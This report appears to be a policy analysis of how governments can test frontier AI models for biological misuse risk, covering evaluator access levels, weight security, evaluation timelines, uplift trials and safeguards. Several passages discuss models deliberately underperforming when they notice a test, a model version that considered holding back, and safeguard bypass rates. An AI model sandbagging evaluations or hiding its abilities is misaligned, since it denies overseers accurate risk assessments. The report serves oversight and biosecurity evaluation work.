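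Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the released version is no longer close to the one tested. If the developer adds training that improves laboratory troubleshooting, a reassuring result will be out of date on the day of release. If it improves refusal training, the evaluators may report a weakness that no longer exists. Filters can change even faster than weights. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters in August, earlier tests of those filters no longer applied to the product, although tests of the underlying model remained valid.

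The simplest remedy is for the developer to freeze a release candidate and give evaluators a digital fingerprint of its files, a short code that would almost certainly change if the files changed. The evaluators could then use the fingerprint at launch to confirm that the released model is the one they tested. Few developers would accept a complete freeze for a month, so an authority also needs a rule for small changes.

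An authority could use a rule from the Code of Practice to decide whether the released version of a model needs a new examination after an earlier version has been tested. The rule is meant to spare developers from repeating full assessments of similar models. It counts a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if it meets three conditions: the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are at most negligibly higher, and no known difference between the models would materially raise the risk. If the released version failed any of these conditions, the authority could ask for a new examination. A biologist should also compare some of the two versions' answers, because quick benchmarks can rank models wrongly, as the screening scores for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 showed.

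### How far they can look inside

At the shallowest level, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access, and they include access to reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works toward an answer. Traces help a biologist tell whether a model lacks the knowledge to answer or is holding back. A version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered holding back, and an evaluator who saw only its final answers might have mistaken that for a lack of knowledge.

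Questions alone can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular hazardous answer in 0.5 per cent of attempts, and evaluators ask the question 200 times:

P(never seeing the answer) = 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The evaluators would miss the answer more than a third of the time, while a product with a million users would probably produce it often. Log-probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each next word-fragment is, can reveal such an answer without hundreds of repeats. They work best for short answers, since a model can phrase a long one in many ways. Charnock and colleagues class log-probabilities as grey-box access, along with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data that the evaluators choose. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. It is particularly relevant to open-weight models because users can train them in the same way.

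With white-box access, evaluators can also examine and change the model's internal calculations as it runs. Researchers have used these methods on open models to find hidden abilities and signs of deliberate underperformance that they had not found by questioning the models. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying them on a closed commercial model, so the benefits for biological testing are still unproven.

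Internal documents also help evaluators decide what to test and how to interpret the results. If evaluators know that the developer removed most virology from the training data, they can check whether the removal worked. If they have transcripts of the company's own tests, they can see whether a low score came from weak ability or a faulty test. Disclosures are often less informative than this. OpenAI, for example, gave the evaluator METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could not verify this from the statement alone. Developers have been more forthcoming about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of safety filters, with details of their design and known weaknesses.

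One kind of access can partly compensate for another, but Charnock and colleagues conclude that different kinds are not true substitutes. Log-probabilities, for instance, let evaluators get a precise result from fewer runs when time is short, but a team with three days could make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

### Access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues combine these options into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match them to the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires "adequate" access, with particular kinds of access "as appropriate". It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of the most powerful models accept as the best available, and "state of the art" means the forefront of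 research and technology beyond best practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, reasoning traces, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | System prompt, tools, topics included in or excluded from training, statements about internal tests, design of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
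| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model selects words, and the filters' responses | AL1 plus tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | AL2 plus internal calculations, custom training methods and direct access to filters | AL2 plus detailed training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative methods |

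The levels give governments and developers a common vocabulary, but how well they match the Code is open to dispute. Under the Code, evaluators should get access to internal calculations where appropriate, while the paper reserves most of this access for AL3. An EU official could therefore reasonably ask for more than AL1 without claiming that the request was innovative. The paper warns that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

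AL1 also provides for more time than many evaluators have had. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most risks and methods. If best practice is defined by what developers accept, they could keep the standard low by all offering little, but a stated number of days makes that harder.

Charnock and colleagues describe AL3 as experimental and say it might be suitable where a release decision depends on the evaluation. Under tiered oversight, release would depend on every full examination, but requiring AL3 each time would be premature because nobody has tried its most intrusive methods on a closed model. AL2 is a better starting point, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide it now without significant security risks. An authority could then ask for particular parts of AL3 when a model was close to a tier boundary or seemed to be hiding its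 capabilities.

### Who holds the copy

A government that takes its own copy of a reduced-safeguard model gives thieves another place to steal it from. The missing safeguards add less to this danger than one might expect. Filters usually run separately from the model, so someone who steals the ordinary version's weights doesn't get the filters either, and refusal training can be cheap to undo. The danger of theft depends mostly on how many copies exist and how well their holders guard them.

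An evaluator's account may give access to the model without the filters that apply to ordinary customers' accounts. Someone who steals the evaluator's login could then use the unfiltered model without the expensive hardware needed to run stolen weights. An authority must therefore protect its staff's accounts as carefully as any copy of the weights.

Testing on the developer's premises avoids making an extra copy of the model or setting up a remote login. Evaluators can read sensitive documents in a supervised room, and the developer's engineers are nearby if something breaks. But a dozen biologists may have to travel for a month, and a study with a hundred participants would be awkward to hold in a company's offices. The company can also watch the evaluators work, and officials would hesitate to bring classified questions into a building they do not control.

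A government facility is best for classified questions, but it needs hardware that can run a frontier model and people who can maintain it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors of frontier models. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work. The proposal concerns hacking, but biological testing would also need the life scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

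Any government copy should be at least as secure as the developer's own. Under the Code of Practice, developers should keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in transit, decrypt them only in temporary memory, and run background checks on people who could access them. The standard outside threat they should defend against is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A government's copy of a frontier model might attract a foreign intelligence service with far more money and time. Developers that sign the Code must also report a theft of weights within five days, and a government holding a copy should accept a similar duty to warn the developer.

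Evaluators using a secured interface work remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can still fine-tune the model and see log-probabilities, and the developer can log what they do and cut off a compromised account. Those logs could also reveal the government's test questions to the developer. The Code bars signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, but an outsider can't easily check that they comply. Security measures can also interfere with testing. Limiting the number of answers per hour makes it harder to reconstruct a model from its outputs, but may leave evaluators with too few results for reliable statistics.

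Better technology could reduce these conflicts. A developer could put its model, and a government its questions, into a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer, without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools must become more efficient for very large models and easier to operate. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI began work in March 2026 with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential.

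For now, a secured interface is the best default for biological testing, because most of the work is asking the model questions and grading its answers. Evaluators could visit the developer to read internal documents, and use a government facility only for classified questions. The developer should also keep the tested version available for later comparison, which would remove one reason for the government to keep a copy.

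### A biological evaluation in 30 days

A 30-day window contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so it only just meets the Code's example of 20 business days and could fall short if it includes a public holiday. The calendar below uses illustrative durations and assumes that the model arrives on a Monday and that eight people examine it through a secured interface.

| Timing | Step | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
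| Months before | Write and check test questions; get ethics approval for a standard study; vet staff; agree security terms | Must begin earlier |
| Weeks before | Recruit and screen participants; set thresholds; try the software on a checkpoint or the previous model | Must begin earlier |
| Days 1–2 | Confirm the version, its settings and the evaluators' access | Yes |
| Days 2–5 | Run automated question sets with and without safeguards | Yes |
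| Days 3–12 | Specialists probe the model and read its reasoning traces | Yes |
| Days 8–19 | Fine-tune the model and repeat the question sets | Yes, if the training data are ready |
| Days 8–19 | Run a computer-based study with participants | Yes, if participants are ready on day 8 |
| Days 15–23 | Test the safeguards on the release candidate | Yes |
| Days 22–25 | Grade participants' work, repeat faulty tests and check for changes to the model | Yes, with almost no slack |
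| Days 24–30 | Write the findings, hear the developer's corrections and brief officials | Yes |
| After day 30 | Run a laboratory trial with participants | Cannot fit |
| After day 30 | Develop and check a new test for an unexpected hazard | Rarely fits |
| After day 30 | Have a second team repeat the main results | Cannot fit |

Eight people working for 22 weekdays provide about 35 staff weeks. The full examination in the earlier cost estimate took 40, so the team must do about five staff weeks of preparation before the model arrives. With only one week of access, the team would finish the automated questions and three days of specialist probing but would not have begun the study with participants. Charnock and colleagues likewise say that evaluators with one to three weeks of access often find only obvious vulnerabilities and usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

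The computer-based study is the hardest part to fit in. If half the participants cancel, or the developer replaces the model on day 15, the team cannot start again. An authority that expects several releases a year could keep a pool of screened volunteers and run the comparison group, which works without the model, before day 1. That would save time but weaken the study slightly, because the two groups would not work under identical conditions.

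A laboratory trial would not fit within 30 days, however well prepared, because participants have to learn techniques, wait for cultures to grow and repeat steps that fail. Eight weeks of laboratory work would take nearly twice that long, and the results would still need to be analysed. The authority could instead run the trial on the previous model and use quick tests to estimate how much the new one has improved. If the previous model already gave enough uplift for a strict tier, the authority can place a stronger successor in that tier at once. If it gave little, the authority cannot use the old trial to clear a successor that scores much higher on the quick tests.

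A trial of the new model could start during the 30 days and continue while trusted partners use it, with a report due before public release. If the developer skips the partner phase, the model would already be on the market when the trial ended. The developer of a hosted model could still tighten filters or restrict accounts in response, but a developer that had released open weights could not recall the downloaded copies.

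## Measuring biological uplift

A 30-day examination allows time for three kinds of biological test: sets of questions, probing by specialists, and computer-based tasks that people attempt with or without the model. A randomised trial in a physical laboratory comes closest to measuring what a government wants to know, but it can take more than a year from planning to results. Question sets and probing measure what a model can do, so evaluators have to infer how much it would help somebody. Computer-based studies and laboratory trials measure that help directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

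| Test | What it measures | Time | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model's knowledge and reasoning | Months to write, hours or days to run | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Specialist probing | The most that skilled users can get from the model | Days to weeks | How well they would have done without it |
| Computer-based tasks with and without the model | The model's effect on people's answers, plans and designs | Two weeks to two months | Whether those people could do the physical work |
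| Randomised laboratory trial | The model's effect on hands-on success | Weeks in the laboratory, a year or more in all | What newer models or better-trained users would achieve |

### Question sets

Evaluators usually compare a model's score on a question set, or benchmark, with the scores of human experts. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), people with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38 per cent on a biology set and 48 per cent on a chemistry set. Models first reached the expert level on open-ended questions in 2024, and the best now exceed it by up to 60 per cent. A model can beat a baseline of 38 per cent and still get most of the answers wrong, so these comparisons sound more alarming than they are. Troubleshooting questions are closer to what a struggling beginner would ask. METR (2026), a post by one of the researchers behind the main laboratory trial,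 reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on such questions in their own specialities.

Question sets are cheap to run on a new model but expensive to write. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, the set on which o3 did so well, cost $0.4 million. It puts LAB-Bench, a broader set on practical biology, at $2.9 million, more than the $1.9 million cost of the laboratory trial. Question sets also become less useful as models improve. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that models had come close to perfect scores on parts of LAB-Bench, which dates from 2024, and replaces it with more than 1,900 harder tasks. Low scores used to reassure evaluators, since a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to replace one, but high scores show only that evaluators need another kind of test.

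Newer sets resemble laboratory work more closely. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), models reasoned fairly well from experimental results to conclusions but did worse where an expert would rely on tacit knowledge, the practical sense of what usually works that people rarely write down. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asks for a plan in a single reply, although scientists normally go back and forth with a model. It also acknowledges that its scores don't show whether experiments would go better. The scores could be too low, because a conversation would let the model correct its mistakes, or too high, because an experiment might expose mistakes that graders had missed.

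Some tests now give models whole tasks instead of questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets AI agents multi-step tasks that need both biology and programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. One OpenAI model also wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. This is stronger evidence of ability than a quiz score because the instructions had to work, but it is weak evidence of how much a model would help a beginner who has no robot.

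### Probing by specialists

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge whether its advice would work. They can follow up on a worrying answer, notice hazards that no test question covers, and catch fluent but wrong answers that an automatic grader would accept. Much of Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5 came from such exercises.

Probing can't produce an uplift figure, because the specialists have no comparison group. A virologist who finishes with a good plan may have been able to write one without the model. Specialists also fill gaps in a model's advice without noticing. An authority should therefore use probing to find out what to measure, and to check whether answers that score well in question sets are any good.

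### Computer-based tasks with and without the model

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of questions and tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with access to AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long coding task, with or without the models. Novices had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

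The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, though both the study and Chan and colleagues report it as novices with models being 4.16 times more accurate. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, about three and a half times the original rate, or a gain of 12 percentage points. The effect is large by either measure, but a government that multiplied success rates by 4.16 would overstate it, and the error would be greater at higher starting rates.

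On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The comparison with experts is less reliable than the one between novices, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time.

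Novices gained nothing from the models on one long virology task, for which both groups had received the main scientific paper they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' advantage elsewhere came partly from finding the right literature. If so, the measured uplift depends on how well the control group can search. But the evidence from this task is weak, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

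The written tests had many questions but only ten participants, some of whom may have been unusually good or bad at using AI. Some people in the study had evaluated language models before, unlike an ordinary novice. Everyone knew whether they had a model, which could have affected how hard they tried. These weaknesses make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they probably don't account for all of the effect.

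UK AISI reports an effect of similar size on planning. According to Transformer, it found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet, and it tested feasibility in a real laboratory. A fivefold increase could be from 1 to 5 per cent or from 15 to 75 per cent, which would call for very different responses, so an authority needs both success rates as well as the ratio. UK AISI also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. This shows that inexperience is not an absolute barrier, but measuring uplift also requires knowing how many novices succeed without a model.

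*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a July study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports widespread weaknesses in the safeguards of 14 leading models. The study simulated novice and knowledgeable users instead of recruiting people, so it does not estimate uplift. Its laboratory evidence is also unclear. The abstract says that physical tests confirmed some of the models' designs, but the introduction says the team did not carry out the synthesis, for biosafety reasons.

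### The 2025 laboratory trial

Early laboratory studies were small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make ordinary bacteria produce a harmless marker, using either an AI model or only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that earlier studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer. Their own trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, had 153 participants.

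Most of the participants were undergraduates, half of them studied biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in a BSL-2 laboratory for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions five days a week. Five tasks modelled the main steps of making a virus from a genetic sequence, using a gene therapy virus as a harmless stand-in. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, trained them only in safety and general AI use, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety filters.

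To limit bias, the team registered the trial's main outcome before participants began work. Two coordinators collected samples from both groups and mixed them, so that the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The participants could not be blinded, because they knew whether they were using a model.

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

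Participants with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session (79.7 against 62.5 per cent). Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

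Because so few people finished, the team later combined the evidence from all the tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). This suggests modest help, with about an 86 per cent probability that the true effect is positive. The analysis deserves less weight than the main outcome because the team did not plan it in advance. It also applies only to one task at a time. The trial did not test whether AI helps somebody find premises, obtain materials and join all the steps together.

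### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5 per cent of novices succeed without a model, and an authority wants to know whether a new model raises this to 10 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The second figure is called the trial's power. A standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

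n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the desired power. The 0.075 is the average of the two success rates, and 0.925 is the matching failure rate. The first square root represents the random variation to expect if the model makes no difference, and the second the variation to expect if it does. The result is:

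n = (0.7301 + 0.3115)² ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 434

The authority would need about 434 people in each group, or 868 in all. The 2025 trial had fewer than a fifth as many. By the same formula, a trial of its size has about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent. Hong and colleagues give a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, starting from the 6.6 per cent they observed and testing only for improvement. On either estimate, a trial of this size would probably miss an effect that doubled the number of successful novices.

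Detecting a larger effect takes fewer people. About 75 in each group, almost exactly what the trial had, would be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 5 to 20 per cent. The null result is therefore fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not quadruple novices' success rate, but poor evidence that they did not double it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that the result gives some confidence there was no large effect.

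The trial was too small because the researchers had expected a larger effect. They predicted that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would succeed, and 75 people in each group would have given them 90 per cent power to detect that difference. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12 and 27 per cent. All of these groups overestimated both what novices could do without the models and how much the models would help.

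Enrolling 868 people at the 2025 trial's average of about $12,400 each would cost $10.8 million, slightly more than CAISI's regular annual budget. The true figure would be lower because, according to METR, most of the costs are fixed and adding another model to a trial is straightforward. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since four people had to work on the trial for over a year.

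An authority could also learn more from a small trial by choosing tasks that more novices can complete. Detecting a doubling of the odds takes about 515 people in each group if 5 per cent succeed without help, but about 136 if half do. This is partly why the results on growing cells were clearer than those on the whole sequence. But a model may help most with routine tasks, so a trial of easy tasks could mislead the authority about hard ones. Recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, avoids some of this problem.

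### Why high scores and a null result can both be true

A benchmark tests the model on questions written by experts, who know the right terms and include the relevant facts. A novice in the laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge the model's reply and then carry out the advice by hand. Participants in the 2025 trial also had good free alternatives to AI models. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a technique is easier to copy after watching someone do it.

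A trial can also miss small improvements when success requires completing a long sequence of tasks. If a novice has a 40 per cent chance of completing each of three tasks, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. A model that raised the chance on each task to 50 per cent would nearly double the chance of completing all three, to 12.5 per cent, but a trial with 76 people in each group would usually find no significant difference.

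Some commentators attributed the null result to tacit knowledge, arguing that a chatbot can't teach manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined a planning decision that needed only a computer, within one of the central tasks. According to the original coding, 56 participants in the AI group had requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them went on to finish the task, so most appeared to have failed at the bench.

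The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 took a correct plan into their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent that the original coding implied. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often gave wrong answers on this task. The 41 per cent may be too high, since people who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on work. Even so, the reanalysis shows that part of the barrier was the models' mistakes, which better models can remove.

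*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written by SecureBio scientists, takes this argument further. It says that a beginner can learn basic techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. It also points out that 7,500 students, including teenagers, compete each year to engineer biological systems. Those students usually have teachers and equipped laboratories, so their success is weak evidence about what an isolated attacker could do. The trial better supports the claim about basic techniques, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells growing without a teacher. But hardly anyone completed the central sequence in eight weeks, even with materials and equipment provided. Lack of experience is apparently a weak barrier to single techniques and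 a stronger one to a whole project.

### What a 2025 trial says about 2026 models

The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Four frontier models came out during the trial, including GPT-5 in August, with about two weeks left. The paper was published in February 2026. By the time a government could act on the result, many users had already replaced the models that were tested.

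Newer models differ in ways that directly affect the result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly worded questions better, which matters most to beginners. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that increasingly run some biological design work on their own, where earlier models gave users instructions to follow. The 2025 trial tested advice in a chat window, so it could not show what happens when a user hands over a whole computer-based step.

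Robots may eventually reduce the need for manual skill too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still had to build it, prepare its chemicals, restock it and fix some breakdowns. Its published demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules. Turner notes that the work neither shows that novices could use such a laboratory for dangerous biology nor measures how much it would help them.

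None of this proves that a trial of current models would find a large effect. Novices still have to keep samples uncontaminated, and those who correct one planning error may then run into another difficulty. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated trials with more advanced models as future work. The 2025 trial remains useful because it established how often novices succeed without AI, which specialists had disagreed about. If 20 per cent of novices succeed with a new model in a later trial, the authority will know that this is unusual.

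METR proposes running a trial about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that evaluators run on each model. An authority could then give its question sets to the models that participants used in the trial, and learn which scores correspond to real success in the laboratory. The plan would not suit open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them. METR also notes that the 2025 trial covered only one danger, a novice doing unfamiliar laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps a skilled team design something new would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established procedure to compare their work with.

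A laboratory result must also be translated into a level of danger, which no experiment can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The doubling is an educated guess, but it illustrates that risk need not rise as fast as uplift, since most novices don't want to cause an outbreak. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the results of a completed trial and one another's forecasts.

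### The sceptical case of 2024

In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made the best-known sceptical case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argued that the research was immature, often speculative and not transparent enough, and that the available studies did not show an immediate risk from existing models. The controlled studies available at the time supported them. Chan and colleagues' review describes early experiments that found little evidence that language models added much to what people could already do with the internet.

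Later work has supported the sceptics' criticism of the methods, including their warning against treating benchmark scores as a measure of danger. The 2025 laboratory trial was far more careful than most earlier studies, and its main result surprised many specialists who had expected a large effect. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk as a result.

Their reassurance about the models has held up less well. Novices with mid-2025 models did much better than novices with only the internet on most of Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks, and UK AISI found a large gain in planning. The reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that a temporary fault in the models explains part of the missing uplift. The sceptics had asked for better ways to study future models, so these findings limit their conclusion to the models of 2024 without showing that it was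 wrong at the time. The findings do not support citing the paper today as evidence that current models are safe.

### Weak elicitation and models that notice tests

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best through good instructions, suitable tools and repeated attempts. An evaluator who does this badly will underestimate the model. Zhang and colleagues found clear signs of weak elicitation among their novices. On one molecular biology set, models working alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices using models scored 25.3 per cent. The novices were ignoring good answers or failing to ask for them.

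The laboratory trial may have had the same problem. Participants received four hours of training in AI use before being randomly assigned to groups. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. But Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. A future trial could settle the question by adding a third group, whose members work with a coach who is experienced with the model but knows no biology. If the coached group did much better, that would show the model could provide more help than novices can get from it on their own.

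Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models on choosing and running specialised biological software, and found that adding biological detail to the instructions improved some results but not others. An evaluator should therefore try several ways of asking and report the best result as well as the average. BenchBench-Protocol does this by showing how the expected best score changes over up to ten attempts, though a novice benefits from the extra attempts only if he can recognise which one is good.

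Refusals cause a more basic error. Lee and colleagues found that the leading closed models often declined hazardous questions or that filters blocked their answers. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 48 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 80 per cent if evaluators leave out the refusals, as *ABC-Bench* does, and 48 per cent if they count refusals as wrong, as Zhang and colleagues did for models on one of their tasks. The lower figure gives some indication of how the public product performs. Neither figure reliably measures the model's underlying ability, since the refused questions may have been the hardest. To measure that ability, evaluators need a version with reduced safeguards.

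A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform. Better instructions may not solve this problem, because the model already has the skill. An evaluator can check for it by writing pairs of tasks that require the same skill, one on a hazardous subject and one on a harmless subject. If the model does well on the harmless tasks and badly on the hazardous ones, the evaluator has reason to read its reasoning traces or fine-tune it. If it does badly on both, it probably lacks the skill, although a model that deliberately underperformed on everything would produce the same result.

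Trials with people are somewhat protected against this because participants ask hundreds of ordinary, badly phrased questions over several weeks, which looks much more like normal use than an examination does. Using harmless materials also makes the model less likely to hold back. That helps in measuring skill, but the trial then provides little evidence of how the same model would respond to someone whose harmful purpose was obvious.

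### What evaluators should report

Many developers publish biological test results without enough detail for an outsider to judge them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. As an example, it cites OpenAI's report on o3, for which the company changed a published test from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't compare the score with other companies' scores unless they know exactly what changed.

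The standard covers six subjects: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation of the model's ability, model performance, human performance, and interpretation of the results. For elicitation, evaluators should report the exact model version and which safeguards were active. For model performance, they should report the number of runs and the uncertainty as well as a score. They should also describe the human experts and how they took the test, which would have made the time limits in comparisons like Zhang and colleagues' easy to spot.

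The requirements most useful to a government concern how test results are interpreted. Evaluators should say which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they wrote this down before testing, because a developer that has committed itself in advance can't easily explain away an alarming score. Evaluators should also report notable disagreements about what the results mean, and how long they had to consider the results before release.

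Publishing everything could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive details from the public version if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. An evaluator with early access would be well placed to serve as that body if it has permission to publish.

The standard measures how well a company reports a test, so a full account of a poor test could score highly. It is written mainly for benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on studies with people. For these studies, a government should require the success rate in each group, the uncertainty around the difference, and the smallest effect that the study had a good chance of detecting. With those figures, a minister reading about the 2025 trial would have seen straight away that "no significant difference" was consistent with a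 doubling of the success rate.

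## From test result to release decision

A highly capable model with strong safeguards may help an attacker less than a weaker model with hardly any. Besides the capability result, an authority deciding on a release therefore needs to know how much uplift remains with the safeguards in place and how likely a determined user is to get past them.

Test scores can reflect both a model's capability and its tendency to refuse questions. SecureBio combines several biosecurity tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, and some newer models score lower on it than older models from the same family because they refuse more of the questions.

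### The uplift that remains

For a given user and task, the remaining uplift is roughly:

remaining uplift = P(bypass) × uplift without safeguards + (1 − P(bypass)) × uplift with safeguards

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a group's chance of success by 20 percentage points without safeguards and by 2 points when the safeguards hold. If the group has a 10 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, the expected uplift is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points. If it has a 50 per cent chance, the expected uplift from the same model is 11 points.

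The chance of a bypass depends on the user. A curious student may give up after a few refusals, while a funded group can keep trying for months. An authority needs a separate estimate for each type of user. If its testers had only a few days, it should allow for a higher chance than they found.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading developers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards by function into capability limits (such as filtering training data), refusal training, detection, access controls and help for outside defenders. Detection relies partly on classifiers, automated systems that check questions and answers. In mid-2025, all the Forum's members mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring in their safety frameworks, but only some mentioned data filtering or staged release.

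Capability limits reduce the uplift available even to someone who gets past every filter, whereas most other safeguards stop helping once someone bypasses them. The Forum recommends several imperfect layers that fail independently. If two filters each stop 90 per cent of hazardous requests and fail independently, 1 per cent get through both. If they miss the same requests, 10 per cent get through. Evaluators have to test the layers together to find out how much their failures overlap.

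### A common standard for safeguards

Developers have no agreed way to judge whether their safeguards work, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It recommends that they report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with how often their safeguards block harmless questions. They should also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. An authority needs these last two figures, among others, to estimate the remaining uplift.

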